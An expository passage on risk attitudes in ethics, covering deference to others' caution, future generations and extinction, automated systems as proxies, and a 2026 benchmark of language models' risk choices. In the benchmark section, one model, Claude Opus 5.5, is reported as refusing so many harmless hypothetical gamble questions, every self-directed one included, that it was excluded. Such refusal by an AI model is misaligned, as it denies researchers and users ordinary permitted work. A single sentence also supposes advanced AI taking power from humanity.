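Lena could also accept the plain average if the risks are small, independent and frequent. She would refuse to drill once, but a package of ten independent gambles of the same kind is worth about 2 to her. A rule that sometimes overrides her may therefore serve her well over time, even by her own cautious standards. This reasoning does not apply to a single project that could ruin her, and there she has good reason to insist on extra weight. The weighted average would protect her against two people like Ruth, but not against three.

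Comparing the strongest complaints protects both kinds of minority from being outvoted, so either minority could accept this method, but a majority might not. When two people are like Lena, for example, the method lets Ruth impose a risk on them that neither wants.

The neighbours may also be able to change the gamble. If Ruth gives Lena something they both value at 0.8 units, whether or not the drilling succeeds, then drilling is worth 0.2 to Ruth, 0.1 to Omar and 0.09 to Lena, so none of them has reason to veto it. A planner can seldom make such a precise bargain with five million people, and if each of them had a veto, some would demand more compensation than their caution justified. She could still use part of what the bolder residents gain to compensate the cautious ones, or to make the project safer, before deciding whose attitude should prevail.

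## Does deference reach people who may never exist?

A planner can't bargain with people who haven't been born, or ask them how much risk they would accept. Yet some choices, such as how much carbon to emit, matter more to them than to anyone now alive. Buchak argues that we should make such choices very cautiously. She assumes that climate policy should respond to the preferences of everyone in a government's charge, including people who will live in the next 200 years or so, and that future people's interests count about as much as ours. Since we don't know their attitudes to risk, the Risk Principle requires us to choose as if they all had the most cautious reasonable attitude.

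Buchak argues against using our own attitudes to risk as a stand-in for those of future people. Elected officials can decide for their constituents, she says, because their constituents have authorised them, but future people have authorised nobody. A small group can also stand in for a larger one if it resembles it in the relevant ways, but she thinks we have no good reason to believe that future people will feel about risk as we do.

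### A cautious climate policy

Buchak illustrates the argument with two simplified policies. An industrious policy allows any level of emissions, and a precautionary one limits them. She assumes that the policies affect welfare as follows:

| | Chance of 6°C of warming | Future people, if it happens | Present people, if it happens | Everyone, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrious policy | 5% | −10,000 | −1,000 | 500 |
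| Precautionary policy | 1% | −10,000 | −1,000 | 0 |

For a risk-neutral future person, the industrious policy is worth −25 and the precautionary one −100, so she would accept the extra danger. With r(p) = p²·⁵, which is close to Buchak's rough limit on reasonable caution, the industrious policy is worth about −764 and the precautionary one about −248, so she would want the limits on emissions. Much less caution would also lead her to want them, since any exponent above about 1.2 is enough.

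Present people have less to lose. If they are risk-neutral, the industrious policy is worth 425 to each of them and the precautionary one −10. Buchak replies that future people have more at stake and are at least as numerous, so the decision can be no riskier than an even balance between the two groups. If the groups are the same size and we add up the differences between the policies' values, precaution wins by 516 to 435 for each pair of people. But if we attribute r(p) = p² to future people, the 516 falls to 325 and the industrious policy wins. Unless future people greatly outnumber us, her conclusion then depends on a limit that she calls speculative.

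Buchak offers her principle as an alternative to the strong Precautionary Principle, which requires serious precautions whenever we can't rule out serious harm. Critics complain that the Precautionary Principle is vague about which harms count and ignores the downsides of precautions. Buchak's rule has no threshold for serious harm, and it counts every downside. With r(p) = p²·⁵, a future person would accept the industrious policy if its benefit were about 1,086 instead of 500, while a risk-neutral person would need only 421. A rule that considered only the worst outcome could not choose between the policies, because both might lead to −10,000.

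### Survival as a gamble

If we owe future people this much caution about the climate, we may owe them the same caution about whether humanity should continue. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, uses this idea to challenge longtermism, the view that our most urgent priorities are to secure a long future for humanity and to improve the lives in it. Longtermists usually argue that pursuing these priorities does the most good on average. Pettigrew asks what follows if we keep their account of what is good but choose by a cautious rule instead of by the average.

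He imagines a donor who can do nothing, give to a Happy Future Fund that makes extinction less likely, or give to a Quiet End Foundation that works towards a painless end to humanity. The value of a future is the pleasure it contains minus the pain, and one unit is a year of extraordinarily happy human life. Ten billion people living like this for a billion years would be worth 10¹⁹ units. The table gives his figures for what happens if the donor does nothing, and the weight each future receives if r(p) = p¹·⁵.

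| Future | Value | Probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | about 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

Either charity can change the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the other three probabilities rise or fall in proportion. The Happy Future Fund lowers the probability of extinction, so it makes both long futures more likely. On average this does more good than harm, because the happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one. The average gain from a donation is equivalent to about a billion extra years of very happy life.

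The cautious rule reverses this. The happy future is the best outcome and very unlikely, so its weight is less than a three-hundredth of its probability. The miserable future is the worst outcome, so its weight is one and a half times its probability. The miserable future therefore counts for almost five times as much as the happy one, and making both more likely does more harm than good. The rule ranks the Quiet End Foundation first, doing nothing second and the Happy Future Fund last. On these figures, any exponent above about 1.41 gives the same ranking. This does not require extreme caution, since someone with r(p) = p¹·⁵ would still turn down a guaranteed 35 for an even chance of 100 or nothing.

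So far, this applies only to cautious donors who use their own attitude to risk in moral choices. Pettigrew extends it to every donor by arguing that people who impose a risk of harm on others should use an average of the others' risk functions, with extra weight for the cautious. The donor doesn't know which population will exist, but Pettigrew thinks she should refuse a risk if she would refuse it on behalf of each population that might exist. Since most people today seem to be averse to risk, he expects every possible population to contain many cautious people. Unlike Buchak, he would use evidence about people's attitudes to risk even when it is inconclusive.

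The ranking survives some changes to the model, such as a higher or lower starting probability of extinction. But if art and science made the happy future more than about two and a half times as valuable, a donor with r(p) = p¹·⁵ would prefer the Happy Future Fund. She would also soon switch to that fund if both charities spent part of the money on making good futures more likely, given that humanity survives.

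Pettigrew does not recommend extinction. He hopes nobody will redirect their giving because of the paper, and says he doesn't know what to conclude overall. Mogensen reads him as trying to cast doubt on a way of setting priorities that combines a theory of which populations are best with a theory of rational choice and accepts whatever they jointly imply.

### A prospect with nobody in some of its outcomes

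Pettigrew applies the group's risk function to total welfare, which overrode all ten neighbours in the ten wells case. Mogensen would instead start with what a gamble is worth to each person.

We can't take that first step for future people who may never exist. Suppose Dara will be born only if a town grows, in which case her welfare will be 10. To apply her attitude to risk, we have to rank the possible outcomes by how well off she is in each, and weight the improvements from one to the next. But if the town doesn't grow, she never exists, so she has no level of welfare. Her risk-weighted expected welfare is therefore undefined, and so is any total that includes it.

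Ordinary expected welfare is also undefined for a person who may never exist, but this causes less trouble for people who rank options by expected welfare. In a fixed population, they get the same result whether they first average each person's welfare across outcomes or first total everyone's welfare within each outcome. When the population varies, they can still use the second method, because every outcome has a total. Pettigrew can use it too, but under a cautious rule it can override what everybody wants.

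This is a serious problem for Pettigrew's argument about what every donor should do, since that argument relies on respect for the people affected. It doesn't affect his argument about cautious donors who use their own attitudes. Those donors don't claim to defer to anyone, and their critics must show either that their caution is irrational or that morality forbids them to act on it.

### Counting only people who are certain to exist

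Mogensen considers several ways to rescue deference. The simplest is to apply it only to people who will exist however things turn out, and to judge effects on everyone else by a more impersonal morality.

Derek Parfit's non-identity problem suggests that we need impersonal reasons anyway. Suppose one policy would lead to a future population with good lives, and another to a completely different population whose lives would be much worse but still worth living. Choosing the second policy seems wrong, but the people it creates can hardly complain, because they would not otherwise have existed.

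Mogensen finds this restriction perfectly reasonable, but it makes deference nearly irrelevant to the distant future. It would also remove most of the future people from Buchak's climate model, which treats them as a single group who exist under either policy, with or without the warming. Energy policy and a hotter climate would change where people live, whom they meet and when they have children, and after a few generations these changes would probably affect who exists. That would leave mainly people already alive, including children who may live to see severe warming.

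### Giving non-existence a value of zero

We could instead say that a person who never exists has a welfare of 0, which would give Dara's prospect a welfare level in every outcome. Some philosophers accept this, but Mogensen finds it incredible, because someone who doesn't exist can no more have a level of welfare than a height or a weight.

The proposal also gives strange results when we combine it with caution. Suppose a possible person has a 0.9% chance of a happy life worth 10 and a 0.1% chance of a miserable one worth −10, and otherwise won't exist. If r(p) = p², her prospect is worth

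−10 + 0.999² × 10 + 0.009² × 10 = −0.019

so it counts against whatever policy might create her. But if she were certain to exist, and happiness were still nine times as likely as misery, her prospect would be worth 6.2. The rule treats her chance of being happy as a long shot, when most of the uncertainty is about whether she will exist at all. Any particular future person is very unlikely to exist, because her existence depends on two particular people conceiving a child at a particular time. This repair would therefore count nearly all possible people as reasons against having future generations, even if almost all of them would be happy.

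### Supposing that the person exists

The most promising repair is to ask what a gamble is worth to people on the assumption that they exist. For each population that might exist, we could add up what the gamble would be worth to its members on that assumption. We could then apply the risk function again to the uncertainty about which population will exist. If the population is fixed, this gives the same answer as starting with each person's own prospect.

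Mogensen tests it with an example he credits to Timothy Luke Williamson. Three states are equally likely, everyone has r(p) = p², and a dash means the person does not exist.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afryea, under G and H | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Beom-seok, under G and H | – | 0 | 10 |
| Csaba, under G | 0 | 0 | – |
| Csaba, under H | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The only difference is that H gives Csaba a life worth living in state 3, where G gives him none. Yet the proposed rule values G at 6.67 and H at only 4.56. It would be odd to count that life against H, especially out of respect for the people affected.

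Under G, each state has a different population, so nobody's welfare is uncertain once we know who exists. The totals are 4, 10 and 10, and the rule values them at 4 + (2/3)² × 6 = 6.67. Under H, states 2 and 3 have the same population, so the rule treats them as one event. Within it, Afryea and Beom-seok each face an even chance of 10 or 0, which is worth 2.5 to each, and Csaba's even chance of 1 or 0 is worth 0.25. The event is therefore worth 5.25, and H is worth 4 + (2/3)² × 1.25 = 4.56. Adding Csaba's life groups states 2 and 3 together, so the rule now takes into account Afryea's and Beom-seok's risks, which it left out under G.

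Another approach is to take people one at a time, multiplying what each person's prospect is worth if she exists by her probability of existing. This ranks H above G, by 4.22 to 4.11, but it too can make an option worse when a life worth living is added. Suppose Csaba would exist only in state 1, with a welfare of 10. His contribution is then 10/3, or 3.33. If we also give him a life worth 1 in state 2, his contribution falls to 2/3 × (1 + 0.25 × 9), or 2.17. Mogensen says that he knows of no principle that gives acceptable results when the population varies and also respects people's attitudes to risk when it is fixed. The obvious candidates fail, though this doesn't prove that there is none.

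### Choices that shape attitudes to risk

Our choices can also affect how future people will feel about risk. In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) imagine a woman deciding when to have a child. If she has a child in her turbulent twenties, the child will be equally likely to have a very happy or a very unhappy life, and will grow up cautious. If she waits until her stable thirties, she will have a different child, who is certain to have a satisfactory life and will grow up bold.

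Suppose the first child's life would be worth either 16 or 0, with equal probability, and the second child's would be worth 8. The first child is cautious, with r(p) = p², and would value the gamble at 4, so if the mother has that child, she should have waited. The second child is bold, with r(p) = √p, and would value the gamble at about 11.3, so if she waits, she should have taken the risk. If she must use the attitude of whichever child she has, she will be wrong whatever she does.

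She could avoid this by judging each option by the attitudes of the people who would exist if she chose it. But Kowalczyk and Venkatesh describe another parent, who must choose between raising a child in the suburbs and raising a different child in the city centre. Either child would have an even chance of a happy or an unhappy life. The suburban child would be slightly better off in both cases but cautious about risk, while the city child would be bold. If the suburban child's life would be worth 17 or 1 and the city child's 16 or 0, the suburban child would value their own prospect at 5 and the city child would value theirs at 11.3. Under this rule, the parent must choose the city, although it is worse in both outcomes.

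Buchak's default would avoid both results if the parents couldn't predict their children's attitudes, because the parents would use the same cautious attitude throughout. But the puzzles return if they can predict those attitudes well. Pettigrew's rule for uncertain populations doesn't help much either. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that every possible population would be averse to risk on the whole, and they point out that the same puzzles arise even if populations differ only in how cautious they are.

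### Caution without extinction

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also deny that a cautious person should try to hasten extinction, even if she accepts Pettigrew's view of what is good. If the miserable future worries her most, she can work against it directly by reducing the danger of permanent totalitarianism or ending factory farming. Whatever her attitude to risk, replacing a chance of misery with a chance of a good future is better than replacing it with a chance of extinction. In Pettigrew's model, a donation to the Quiet End Foundation lowers the probability of the miserable future by only about one in a trillion. A project that achieved the same reduction directly would do more good, because it would leave the better futures as likely as before.

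Attempts to end humanity could also make misery more likely. The founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement admits that persuasion would work only if everyone complied. The alternatives involve catastrophes such as war or extreme climate change, which might leave survivors in a worse world. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh give advanced AI as another example, since it might take power from humanity without killing everyone. This risk is a strong practical objection to Pettigrew's conclusion, although it doesn't show that his imaginary painless charity would be a bad choice.

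They find another oddity in applying REU to the fate of civilisations. Suppose there is a 70% chance that all civilisations become utopias, worth 100 each, and a 30% chance that they all become dystopias, worth −100 each. With r(p) = p², one such gamble is worth −2, slightly less than an extinct planet, which is worth 0. Humanity could go extinct now, leaving a second planet to face the gamble. Or it could wait for a technology that would prevent civilisation from arising there, and then go extinct. The technology has a 50% chance of proving feasible.

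On REU, extinction now has a value of −2 and waiting has a value of −15.5, even though waiting might remove a gamble that is not worth taking on the same theory. This is because waiting halves the probabilities of both utopia and dystopia on the other planet, but reduces the weight on utopia from 0.49 to about 0.12 and the weight on dystopia only from 0.51 to about 0.28. This result gives a planner a reason to doubt that REU is the right rule for such choices, whoever's attitude she uses.

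### Where deference still applies

People already alive have attitudes to risk that others can learn, and they can object if somebody ignores those attitudes. Deference to them extends as far into the future as they will live.

Deference may also extend to some people who haven't been conceived. Suppose engineers are burying toxic waste that might leak in 300 years, and a thicker container would make a leak less likely but place some burden on those who live nearby. Nobody knows who will live there, but as long as the choice of container doesn't affect who is born, the engineers don't need to compare different populations. If every group that might live there would want the thicker container, assuming the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk, the engineers can choose it on behalf of whichever group exists.

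Climate policy and efforts to prevent extinction are different because they change who will exist. Deference can't support the full caution Buchak recommends for the climate. Concern for children now alive might support some of it, and other moral reasons could support more. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh suggest, without endorsing it, that a duty to avoid significant risks of harm without consent explains many of our cautious intuitions better than deference does. They note that it would explain why we may give someone a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash without asking how she feels about risk. But this duty would also be hard to apply to people whose lives are worth living and who owe their existence to the risky policy. A donor who wants to prevent extinction still needs some attitude to risk, and she can't choose one by asking what risks the people she might help bring into existence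 would accept.

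## Whose attitude to risk should an automated system act on?

Unlike future people, the users of an automated system can say how much risk they would accept. But one system may choose for thousands of users, and its designer can consider the combined outcome of those choices, which no single user experiences. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, asks on whose behalf such a system acts, and calls this the moral proxy problem.

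Thoma's examples include self-driving cars, trading programs and robots that help nurse patients. These systems make decisions without constant human input, but they can't bear moral responsibility, so she treats them as proxies for people. A system could be the proxy of its user, or of whoever would otherwise have made the decision, in which case we should judge each choice by itself, as that person would face it. Or it could be the proxy of the designers, companies or regulators who control how thousands of copies behave, and then we should judge the combined effect of all the copies' choices.

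The two approaches often lead to the same conclusion when the systems affect one another. LSE's *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021) gives the example of self-driving cars. If we consider all the cars together, we can ask which set of driving styles is safest for everybody. Each owner can see the benefit of a coordinated style, so she may want a standard setting too. Thoma's main claim is that the approaches can lead to different conclusions even when the systems don't affect one another, if the outcomes are uncertain.

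### Ten thousand patients

Suppose a program chooses between the two treatments for 10,000 patients, and whether one patient comes to harm has no bearing on whether another does. Treatment 1 costs them 20,000 years of life in total. Treatment 2 harms about 1,000 of them, who lose 18 years each, so it costs about 18,000 years. The standard deviation, which measures how far the total is likely to stray from this average, is only 540 years:

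18 × √(10,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 18 × 30 = 540

Treatment 2 costs more than Treatment 1 only if it harms at least 1,112 patients, and the chance of that is about one in 8,000.

A designer who cares about the total will therefore choose Treatment 2, even if she is risk-averse. If she applies r(p) = p² to the total, she values Treatment 2 at about −18,300 and Treatment 1 at −20,000. Yet each patient with the same risk function values Treatment 2 at −3.42 and prefers Treatment 1. Similarly, the ten neighbours with separate wells all opposed drilling, although it was certain to increase their total welfare.

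The designer's confidence depends on the harms being independent. The doctors' figure of 10% might be an average of two possibilities, with the true rate equally likely to be 7% or 13% for everyone. Or a single event, such as a contaminated batch of the drug, might determine whether Treatment 2 harms all the patients or none. In both cases, each patient's chance of harm is still 10%, and the average total is still 18,000 years.

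| Pattern of harm under Treatment 2 | Chance that it costs more than Treatment 1 | Value to a designer with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | About 1 in 8,000 | −18,300 |
| True rate of 7% or 13% | 1 in 2 | −20,850 |
| All patients or none | 1 in 10 | −34,200 |

A cautious designer now prefers Treatment 1 in the last two cases. If a single event decides the outcome for every patient, she faces the same gamble as each patient, multiplied by 10,000, and has to choose an attitude to risk as each patient does. Even a modest shared error in the estimate is enough to change her choice.

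The choices in Thoma's own examples are independent. In one, a rescue centre can send its team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. She thinks many people would choose the certain rescue, and that doing so is neither irrational nor immoral. But if a designer has to settle 100 such choices in the same way, taking the gamble saves 150 people on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. Thoma concludes that a system acting as the designer's proxy should be risk-neutral in each choice, while one acting as the user's proxy may need to be cautious.

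Engineers usually specify a measure of success and design the system to maximise its average value. As Thoma points out, this makes the system risk-neutral about that measure. Engineers who use this standard method therefore tacitly treat the system as the designer's proxy, although few people have defended that choice.

Thoma sees a problem with either answer. If self-driving cars copy their owners' caution, it may be almost certain that they will kill more people in total than risk-neutral cars would, and it seems unfair to blame designers who were following the owners' wishes. If the cars are risk-neutral, an owner may have to live with a choice she would never have made. Thoma doubts that designers and owners can share responsibility, because each may have to answer for a choice that makes sense only from the other's position. One reason to follow owners' attitudes is that reasonable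 people disagree about risk, and governments and technology companies arguably shouldn't impose one answer on them. Adjustable risk settings would avoid this.

### Agents that represent people and tools that serve them

In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024), Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán apply the permissive, required and deferential views to AI agents, which are systems that can carry out complex tasks with little supervision. They wrote the report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, with funding from OpenAI.

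On one view, whose attitude to risk a system should act on depends on its role. A proxy agent represents its user, for example by sending emails and arranging meetings in her name, and should defer to her attitude to risk. An off-the-shelf tool only has to produce good results, so its developer may choose the attitude (on the permissive view) or must follow a standard (on the required view). Users can then pick from several tools with published records, much as savers pick a retirement fund. In one set of model portfolios that the report reproduces, the conservative portfolio would have earned 8.1% a year from 1970 to 2014, with a maximum loss of 14%, and the aggressive one 10%, with a maximum loss of 44.4%.

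This distinction is useful because it lets the answer to Thoma's problem vary from one system to another. But the program that chooses between the two treatments could fit either description, and whether a patient is owed deference shouldn't depend on how a company markets its software.

A proxy agent has to learn its user's attitude to risk. It could imitate her past choices, follow her instructions, or ask her to compare options and infer a pattern from her answers. Economists often ask people to compare hypothetical gambles, but Clatterbuck and colleagues consider the results too sensitive to the stakes, the probabilities and the context. They place more trust in people's actual behavior and in how people describe themselves. In a survey of about 22,000 Germans, asking people how willing they were to take risks gave a fairly reliable estimate of their general attitude.

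They therefore suggest that developers could sort users into broad groups by self-description and refine this as the agent learns more. After a bad result, the agent could tell the user that there had been a 20% chance of it and ask whether she still wants such decisions. They advise against treating Buchak's formula, or any other single theory, as true of a user, because different theories seem to fit different people, and even the same person at different times. Their approach seems sensible for frequent choices such as travel bookings. It is less suited to choosing between the two treatments, because a patient's general willingness to take risks may not extend to years of her life, and if she lost 18 years, correcting the program afterwards would be too late to help her.

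Clatterbuck and colleagues also propose guardrails to exclude unreasonable attitudes, even sincere ones. A self-driving car should not copy an owner who drives 30 miles per hour over the speed limit. They also ask whether a developer could responsibly offer an investment agent that might put all of a client's money into lottery tickets. Limiting the investment agent needs more justification than limiting the car, because it would protect the client from her own choices, whereas limiting the car protects other people. They give no general test for when an attitude is too extreme, because they think the answer depends on the stakes and the setting.

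In Buchak's view, a developer who doesn't know the users' attitudes to risk should assume the most cautious reasonable one. Clatterbuck and colleagues reply that this rule treats exposing someone to a loss as worse than denying her a chance of a gain, and so already assumes a strong aversion to risk. They think choosing a default is itself a gamble, and that the developer's choice will depend partly on their own attitude to risk.

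Developers are also responsible for what their agents do. Clatterbuck and colleagues consider it negligent to release an agent without testing how it takes risks, and reckless to release one known to take unreasonable risks. They want developers to publish track records, such as how often an AI travel agent's users miss their flights. They also warn against shifting responsibility to a user by asking for her approval at the last second. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. Uber had disabled an automatic braking system, and the car alerted its safety driver only 0.2 seconds before the impact, but prosecutors charged only her. Investigators named her distraction as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber's safety culture. The case suggests that a company can shift legal liability to someone without making her the person most responsible.

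### How current models take risks for people

Language models also have risk tendencies of their own before anyone adjusts them to a user. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (2026), Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, including Clatterbuck, measured these tendencies in nine models from American and Chinese developers.

In the basic task, a model chose between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or none. The tokens had no value outside the experiment. The sure amount rose in steps, and each model's score was the point at which it stopped gambling, so a lower score indicates more caution. Because of the steps, a model that always chose the option with the higher average payoff would score about 9.5 instead of 10. In one version the model chose for itself, and in two others it had to estimate what a human or another AI would prefer and choose on their behalf.

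| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 | 9.46 | 9.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.58 |

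Kimi K3, Opus 5, GLM-5.2, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick were more cautious for a human than for themselves. Opus 5 was also more cautious for itself than for another AI, while Kimi K3 and Llama 4 Maverick were more cautious for another AI than for themselves. GLM-5.2 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were as cautious for another AI as for themselves. DeepSeek V4 Pro, Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 and Qwen3-8B did not become meaningfully more or less cautious depending on who stood to gain.

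Even the largest shift was small by the standards of the Risk Principle. If every token is equally valuable, Kimi K3's figure of 7.76 corresponds to a weight of 0.39 on the even chance. Someone with r(p) = p² would give it a weight of 0.25 and stop gambling at 5 tokens. Someone at Buchak's rough limit on reasonable caution would stop at 3.33, and none of the models treated an unknown human as nearly that cautious.

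The researchers then gave the tokens a meaning, such as $10 each for the human. They compared each model's choices for the human with those it had made for itself when the tokens were worthless. When money was at stake, seven of the eight models with usable results were more cautious for the human, by between 0.27 tokens (Sonnet 5) and 1.42 (Kimi K3). GPT-5.6 still did not shift.

Mikaelson and colleagues also gave the models 13 decisions that were more realistic. Most models stayed close to risk neutrality in nearly all of them, but Opus 5 was strongly cautious in six. One decision was whether to put a teachers' pension fund into an investment returning 5.5% a year or one with an even chance of returning 12% or 2%. Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were all strongly cautious in this case. One of Opus 5's written answers mentioned that the teachers had not consented to the risk, though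 the researchers warn that such explanations may not reflect how a model reached its choice.

In six of the seven model families the researchers compared over time, the newer model chose the option with the higher average more consistently. Most of the older models could work out the average too, but the details of a situation more often outweighed it in their choices. Claude Opus 5.5, which did not fit the trend, refused so many questions that the researchers left it out of the main analysis. It refused every time it had to choose worthless tokens for itself.

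Clatterbuck and colleagues wrote in 2024 about risk attitudes that developers would have to choose or learn from users. Later experiments suggest that many models are now close to risk neutral by default, whether or not anyone intended it. Mikaelson and colleagues don't know what kind of training is responsible. A developer who wants a proxy agent for cautious people would have to move the model away from this default.

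The evidence for such a default is limited, because the experiments tested only even chances, not small risks of severe harm. They also relied largely on hypothetical gambles, which the 2024 report considered a poor guide to people's attitudes. The default also varies with the stakes. GPT-5.6 was risk-neutral about $10, but with $10 million at stake it gave up about 8% of the gamble's average payoff to avoid the risk. Because the models had to guess what a human would want, the experiments don't show whether GPT-5.6 would follow a cautious user's stated attitude to risk.

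### When a user should accept the designer's reason

Treating many patients does not improve the odds for any one of them. Compared with Treatment 1, Treatment 2 gives about 9,000 patients two extra years each and shortens the lives of about 1,000 others by 16 years each. This adds about 2,000 years overall, as the designer says, but a cautious patient can reasonably prefer not to take part. If she has Treatment 1 instead, nobody else loses anything, so the program can give each patient the treatment she prefers.

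If cautious patients understand the figures and choose Treatment 1, they have chosen to give up the 2,000 years in exchange for safety, and the designer need not worry about answering for the loss. People who buy home insurance are also almost certain, as a group, to pay more than they get back, and this is no reason for an insurer to refuse them for their own good.

The rescue centre is different because the person choosing is not one of the people in danger. Suppose someone knows that she will be one of the four victims but not which one. She has a 25% chance of being saved if the team goes to the accident with one victim, and a 37.5% chance if it goes to the other. She will either live or die, so she should prefer the better chance whatever her attitude to risk. The caution that favoured the certain rescue was about the number of deaths, whereas each victim's own stake is whether she survives.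 This gives the designer a good reason to take the gamble, but the reason applies to a single rescue as much as to a hundred. It is weaker for a victim who already knows that she is alone at her accident, because the gamble sends the team to the other one.

Similarly, Thoma imagines a self-driving car that can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing a pedestrian, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. Someone equally likely to be any of these three people has a 0.1% chance of dying if the car stays in its lane and about a 0.07% chance if it changes lanes. The car's passenger is safe either way, so there is little reason for the car to act on her attitude to risk.

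When a system makes many small choices for the same user, she may also have reason to accept risks she would reject in a single choice, because she herself benefits from the better average. Suppose a navigation app can choose a route that always makes her 2 minutes late or one with a 10% chance of making her 18 minutes late, and she minds every minute equally. With r(p) = p², she would choose the reliable route for a single trip. But, as with repeated small bets, she would prefer the risky route if the app had to choose the same type of route for more than about 230 independent trips.

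A designer can sometimes give users that benefit even if each of them faces the choice only once. If the losses were in money instead of years of life, the designer could choose the risky option for all 10,000 users and share the losses equally. Each user would then lose about 1.8 units instead of 2, which even a cautious user should accept. Nobody can share out lost years of life this way, so the patients still have no such reason to accept Treatment 2.

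Sharing works only if the losses are largely independent, and copies of one system may all rely on the same mistaken estimate. If the true rate of harm were the same for everyone, and equally likely to be 7% or 13%, each user who shared would lose about 1.26 or 2.34 units. A user with r(p) = p² would value that prospect at about −2.07, so she would still prefer to lose 2 for certain. Clatterbuck and colleagues also note that fast, numerous and often correlated automated systems have already had unpredictable effects on markets and other institutions.

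## What follows for releasing a technology that carries a small chance of severe harm to many?

The designer of a medical program can let each patient choose her own treatment, but a company that releases a new technology often can't offer that choice, because the release may affect people who never wanted the product. Suppose a release would affect a million people, each with a 999 in 1,000 chance of gaining 1 unit of welfare, say a day of healthy life, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 600 units, or about twenty months. These figures are invented, and the calculations based on them don't come from a published source.

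A risk-neutral person values the release at 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 600 = 0.399, so she would accept it. Someone with the risk function r(p) = p² values it at −600 + 0.999² × 601, or about −0.20, so he would refuse. The table also includes the power function with r(0.5) = 1/6, Buchak's rough limit on reasonable caution, and a function with a different shape.

| Risk function | r(0.5) | Weight on the 1 in 1,000 chance of harm | Value of the release | Highest acceptable chance of harm |
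|---|---|---|---|---|
| r(p) = p | 0.50 | 0.0010 | 0.399 | About 1 in 600 |
| r(p) = p² | 0.25 | 0.0020 | −0.20 | About 1 in 1,200 |
| r(p) = p²·⁵⁸⁵ | 0.17 | 0.0026 | −0.55 | About 1 in 1,550 |
| r(p) = 1 − √(1 − p) | 0.29 | 0.0316 | −18.0 | About 1 in 361,000 |

The weight on the harm is 1 minus the weight on the better outcome, or 1 − r(0.999). If the chance of harm is q, a power function p^k gives the harm a weight of 1 − (1 − q)^k, which is close to k × q when q is small. So r(p) = p² roughly doubles the weight of a small chance of the worst outcome, and roughly halves the highest chance a person will accept. If everyone's attitude were a power function of this kind, people would disagree only mildly about small risks. The weights that a risk-neutral person and a person at Buchak's limit give to a small chance of harm differ by a factor of about 2.6, and experts' estimates of how likely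 a new technology is to cause harm may easily differ by more.

The person in the last row is slightly bolder about a coin toss than someone with r(p) = p². But her risk function rises very steeply just below certainty, so she gives the chance of harm a weight nearly 32 times its probability. We therefore can't infer how someone feels about a 1 in 1,000 chance from how she feels about a coin toss.

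This is a problem for Buchak's limit, which concerns even chances. If every outcome in the worse half counts five times as much as every outcome in the better half, the highest acceptable chance of harm in the example is about 1 in 1,000. If the function instead has the same general shape as the one in the last row, adjusted so that r(0.5) = 1/6, the highest acceptable chance is about 1 in 37 billion. A company that wants to use the most cautious reasonable attitude has no usable threshold until someone says how much weight a reasonable person may give to very small chances.

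### A thousand victims, or a small chance of a million

The example gives each person's chance of harm but doesn't specify how the harms are related. If they are independent, like most allergic reactions to a drug, about 1,000 people will be harmed, and the number will almost certainly be between 900 and 1,100. If they all depend on a single event, such as the failure of a program that everyone relies on, there is a 99.9% chance that nobody will be harmed and a 0.1% chance that everybody will.

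| | Independent harms | One common event |
|---|---|---|
| Average total welfare | 399,000 | 399,000 |
| Value of the total to a planner with r(p) = p² | About 388,000 | About −201,000 |
| Sum of the values to each person, if everyone has r(p) = p² | About −201,000 | About −201,000 |

A cautious planner who looks at the total accepts the release if the harms are independent, because they nearly average out, as they did across the 10,000 patients. The total would fall below zero only if there were at least 1,664 victims, which is more than twenty standard deviations above the average. The same planner refuses the release if a single event determines whether everyone is harmed or no one is, even though each person faces the same prospect in both cases.

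| View | Independent harms | One common event |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | Either choice | Either choice |
| Required: risk neutrality | Release | Release |
| Required: caution at r(p) = p²·⁵⁸⁵, applied to each person | Don't release | Don't release |
| Required: the same caution, applied to the total | Release | Don't release |
| Deferential, if everyone is risk-neutral | Release | Release |
| Deferential, if everyone has r(p) = p² | Don't release | Don't release |

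If people's attitudes differ, the deferential view also needs a rule for combining them, such as averaging. The view gives the same answer in both columns as long as people care only about their own prospects. Someone who also cares about her neighbours might mind a danger to everybody more than an equal danger to herself alone, and a company that defers to her should take that into account.

Only caution about total harm distinguishes between the two patterns, and it permits the one that is almost certain to leave about 1,000 people badly harmed. This is hard to justify to those people. They could point out that each of them would have refused the gamble, and that a predictable number of victims is no comfort to them.

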